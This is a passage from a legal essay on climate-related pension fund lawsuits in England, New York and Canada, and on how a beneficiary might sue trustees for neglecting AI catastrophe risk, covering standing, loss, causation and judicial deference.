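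The High Court refused permission for the derivative claim, and on 21 July 2023 the Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed the appeal on all grounds, with Lady Justice Asplin giving the judgment. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *McGaughey & Davies v. Universities Superannuation Scheme Limited*, the main reason was that the members were attacking the fund's investment policy and should have challenged it directly, because a derivative claim is an exceptional remedy for a wrong that would otherwise go without one.

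The ruling therefore leaves open whether trustees must plan for climate change. Addleshaw Goddard's *Members' appeal dismissed in fossil fuels claim against trustee* (2023) warned trustees that they could still face challenges to their investment policies. But a commentary on Mondaq discussed the case alongside *ClientEarth v Shell*, in which a shareholder tried unsuccessfully to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy, and concluded that English courts remain wary of challenging directors' reasonable decisions.

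A member who wanted to sue over AI would claim against the trustee for breach of trust, not against its directors on the company's behalf. According to Firman and colleagues, the Pensions Act 1995 invalidates clauses in a scheme's rules that would weaken the trustees' duty of care in investing, so the trustee couldn't rely on one as a defence. The member could also complain to the Pensions Ombudsman for free.

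### Wong v New York City Employees' Retirement System

In May 2023, four public employees and an Oklahoma group that NYC Comptroller (2023) calls anti-union sued three New York City pension funds over their decision to stop investing in companies that own fossil-fuel reserves. They claimed that the trustees had breached their duties of loyalty and care by adopting a blanket policy for political reasons (DLA Piper, *Plaintiffs allege New York Pension Fund trustees breached fiduciary duties*, 2023).

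The case ended on 21 October 2025, when New York's highest court refused a further appeal. A trial judge had dismissed it in July 2024, and an appeal court unanimously upheld the dismissal in March 2025. None of the courts decided whether selling was prudent, although the city's comptroller, Brad Lander, called the last ruling "a clear and decisive victory" (NYC Comptroller, 2025).

In *Wong v New York City Empls.' Retirement Sys* (2025), the appeal court (the Appellate Division, First Department) gave three reasons for ruling against the claimants. First, their defined-benefit pensions were fixed, so they had suffered no injury and had no standing to sue. The court took this reasoning from *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), in which the US Supreme Court held that retirees in a company plan lacked standing. Second, the harm was speculative, because nothing suggested that the funds would be unable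 to pay or that the city couldn't cover a shortfall. Third, New York leaves investment decisions to "politically accountable trustees", and courts may not take over that authority.

The claimants had argued that if they couldn't sue, nobody could. The trial judge answered that the state attorney general can bring proceedings once the state's financial regulator finds wrongdoing, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Wong v. New York City Employees’ Retirement System*. Taxpayers could sue only over fraud or waste, which the claimants hadn't alleged.

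These obstacles would also have stopped a member with the opposite complaint. A New York teacher who sued her fund for ignoring AI catastrophe would receive the same pension whether she won or lost.

### The Canada Pension Plan case

The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board (CPPIB) invests more than C$700 billion for 22 million people. In October 2025, Aliya Hirji, Chloe Tse, Rav Singh and Travis Olson, who can first draw their pensions between 2058 and 2069, took the board to the Ontario Superior Court. They allege that it badly underestimates climate risk, discloses too little and keeps financing fossil fuel expansion. They seek declarations about the board's duties and no money, according to *Legal Challenge to Protect CPP from Climate Risk* by Shift, a group that campaigns on pensions and climate.

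The board's statute requires it to seek the maximum return "without undue risk of loss" and to manage the money in the best interests of contributors and beneficiaries. *Four young Canadians take CPPIB to court to protect their pensions*, a question-and-answer page from the same group, says the phrase "undue risk of loss" appears in more than 40 Canadian laws but no court has interpreted it in substance. A ruling could therefore matter for AI, since the phrase isn't tied to climate. The board's own record may also count against it, since it once called climate change "an existential threat" and in May 2025 dropped its 2050 net-zero target.

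The claimants' most distinctive argument is about fairness between generations. The Canada Climate Law Initiative's *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board sued by beneficiaries* (2026) draws on a 2021 opinion by the pensions lawyer Randy Bauslaugh, who argues that the duty of impartiality stops fiduciaries from favouring today's pensioners over people who will retire decades later. The claimants say the board does this when it takes short-term profits from oil and gas.

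CPP Investments, as the board calls itself, answered that it already considers climate change where it is financially material, and that an action against it is an action against Canadians' retirement security. It then asked the court to throw out the case. Shift's *Protect our pensions* (2026) reports that the board's lawyers argued at a hearing on 12 November 2026 that it owes contributors no fiduciary duty at all. Brezden's *CPP Investments Claims No Direct Fiduciary Duty* (2026) describes the argument as denying a *direct* duty. That version is easier to reconcile with the statute, because a public body can have a duty to run a fund in people's interests without those people having a right to enforce it. The judge had not yet ruled on the board's request when Brezden wrote on 19 November.

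The court will say nothing about climate risk if the board wins, and if the board loses, the claimants will only have won the right to argue their case. The lawsuit may already have had an effect, though. In August 2026 the board published more climate information, which Shift's *CPPIB's climate disclosure shows a snapshot without a strategy* (2026) describes as an apparent response to the suit.

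### Standing, loss, causation and deference in an AI claim

Standing depends mostly on the type of pension. A member with a defined-contribution account loses money when trustees invest badly, so she can usually sue. That is partly why the claim against American Airlines, which concerned 401(k) accounts, reached a trial. American members of defined-benefit plans face the *Thole* rule, but the Supreme Court left room for a narrow exception when it noted that the retirees in that case hadn't shown that mismanagement substantially increased the risk of both the plan and the employer failing.

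An AI catastrophe might well ruin both the plan and the employer. But the trustees' neglect wouldn't have caused the catastrophe, so a claimant would have to plead that their choices left her pension much more exposed to it. She might be able to if the employer made AI chips and the plan held 40% of its assets in AI shares. The Canadian claimants are partly exposed to their plan's losses. Their pensions are set by law, but if the plan runs short and ministers can't agree on a remedy, contributions rise and pension increases stop. English courts don't apply the American injury test, and a beneficiary can generally ask a judge to enforce the trust.

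Proving loss is harder. In *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), a bank had run a family trust for decades while misunderstanding its investment powers and failing to review the shares regularly. The beneficiary inherited about £269,000 and said that competent management would have produced more than £1 million. The English Court of Appeal criticised the bank but awarded her nothing, because she couldn't prove that a prudent trustee would have done better. A trustee who never thought about AI could escape liability in the same way.

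Suppose a member has £100,000, with 30% of it in AI shares, and loses £18,000 when those shares fall by 60%. If a proper review would have led the trustees to hold only 20%, she would have lost £12,000, so the breach cost her at most £6,000. She must also show that a prudent board would have made that reduction, which is difficult when most boards didn't. If her complaint is that the trustees failed to vote for safety tests, she must prove that a single fund's votes would have changed what the developer did, which is close to impossible.

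A pension fund member would do better to sue before any disaster and ask for a declaration or an order, as the Canadian plaintiffs have done. She would not have to measure a loss, but she would have to persuade the judge that the danger was more than conjecture. The New York judges dismissed a shortfall in the pension funds as speculative, and underfunding is much more familiar than losing control of AI.

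Courts defer more to trustees who made a decision about a risk than to trustees who neglected it, because a board that never discussed AI risk has made no judgement for a court to respect. A claimant therefore needs evidence that the trustees overlooked the danger, and a warning letter sent in advance can help provide it. In November 2026 the environmental group Stand.earth hired a law firm to warn six large pension funds that investing in liquefied natural gas projects could expose them to legal action, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Environmental group sends legal warning to pensions over potential LNG investments* (2026). Such a letter doesn't prove anything about the risk, but trustees who have received one can't later say that nobody raised it.

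A realistic claim by a British member with a defined-contribution account might plead that:

1. About 35% of her account depends on AI companies, spread across funds that different managers run.
2. The trustees knew this could be a problem, because they had received the Pensions Regulator's October 2026 guidance on AI concentration and a letter from members.
3. Their minutes and advice contain no assessment of how a severe AI-related shock would affect the scheme.
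4. A competent board would have made one, and comparable schemes did.
5. The court should declare a breach and order the trustees to assess the risk and tell members the result.

The second point would be much weaker if she were worried about loss of control, because that guidance concerns markets.

### A duty to consider and a duty to decide

The fifth item is a request for an assessment, not a sale. None of the four disputes has produced a ruling that trustees must consider climate change. Support for such a duty comes from outside court rulings, including Canadian regulators' warning that ignoring a potentially material factor could be a breach, and Rest's acknowledgement that climate change is a present financial risk. The article that Pension Policy International republished also mentions a June 2025 legal opinion arguing that all investment fiduciaries already have this duty because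 of recent findings on the economic damage from climate change and nature loss. The argument is sensible, but the opinion is not binding.

There is much less support for a duty to reach a particular decision. The USS members wanted the fund to sell its fossil-fuel assets, and the Canadians list exclusions among the measures their board should have taken. No court has ordered either. Judges can check whether trustees gathered information, took advice and gave reasons without choosing investments themselves, but an order to sell would require them to substitute their own view of the market for the trustees'.

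Trustees could therefore obey an order to consider AI catastrophe by commissioning a report, discussing it for an hour and keeping every share. Whether such an order is worth suing for depends on how closely a court would examine the report. Colombo distinguishes disclosure, which only requires a fund to publish information, from due diligence, which can set a standard for how it behaves. CCLI similarly expects the Canadian case to lead fiduciaries to ask how well they have addressed climate change, not just whether they have. If judges accepted this, a report that relied on an obviously flawed model might not count as consideration, and a duty to consider would have some force.

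Writing the duty into statute might not add much. Since 2006, British company directors have had to consider the environment and other interests when they run a company for its shareholders. According to the republished article, lawyers still dispute nearly twenty years later how much weight those interests deserve.

### Where climate is a poor guide to AI

Climate claimants have benchmarks for judging trustees' conduct. McVeigh could compare Rest's conduct with the TCFD's recommendations, and the settlement could refer to the Paris Agreement and a date for net zero. Ontario has required pension plans since 2016 to state whether and how they take account of ESG factors, as Firman and colleagues report, which gives members a statement to test. No comparable standard exists for how a pension fund should assess AI catastrophe, so a judge would have trouble saying what the trustees failed to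 do or writing an order precise enough to enforce.

It is also easier to connect a fund with climate damage than with an AI catastrophe. Accountants can estimate the emissions of the companies a fund invests in, and scientists agree that emissions cause warming. Nobody can calculate how much an AI developer adds to the probability of catastrophe, and some of its work may reduce that probability. A claimant can measure her fund's exposure to AI shares quite accurately, but this helps only if her complaint is about a crash in those shares.

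Past returns also weaken an AI claimant's case. Supporters of the Canadian case can say that fossil-fuel companies did worse than every other sector of the US stock market over twenty years, and that Quebec's public pension manager earned more than 18% on renewable energy over five years, against about 8% for the oil producers in its index. Selling shares in AI developers, however, would have cost a fund money in recent years, and trustees could present the gains from keeping them as proof that they served their members well.

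McVeigh had to argue about savings he couldn't touch until 2055, and a judge could easily think trustees had plenty of time to adjust. A severe AI-aided cyberattack, by contrast, could happen this year, so a 60-year-old member has as much reason to complain as a 25-year-old. That makes it harder to put off dealing with the danger, but it weakens the Canadians' argument about fairness between generations, because old and young members would both suffer.

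But courts are slow. The New York case took almost two and a half years to end on a question of standing, and the Canadians waited more than a year for their first hearing. Evidence about AI goes out of date in that time, so trustees could say that the claim described systems nobody uses any more. They could also adopt an AI policy before the trial and argue that nothing remained to decide, though a claimant who only wanted a policy might regard that as a win.

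Human extinction is the gravest risk from AI, but raising it adds almost nothing to a lawsuit against trustees. No court would be left to award damages, and trustees can answer that considering extinction could not have changed what they bought. The claimant would have to rely on a stewardship claim, where causation is hardest to prove, and the judge might see the case as a political campaign about AI. A well-advised claimant would therefore plead a market collapse or a cyberattack and leave extinction out, even if it was her reason for suing.
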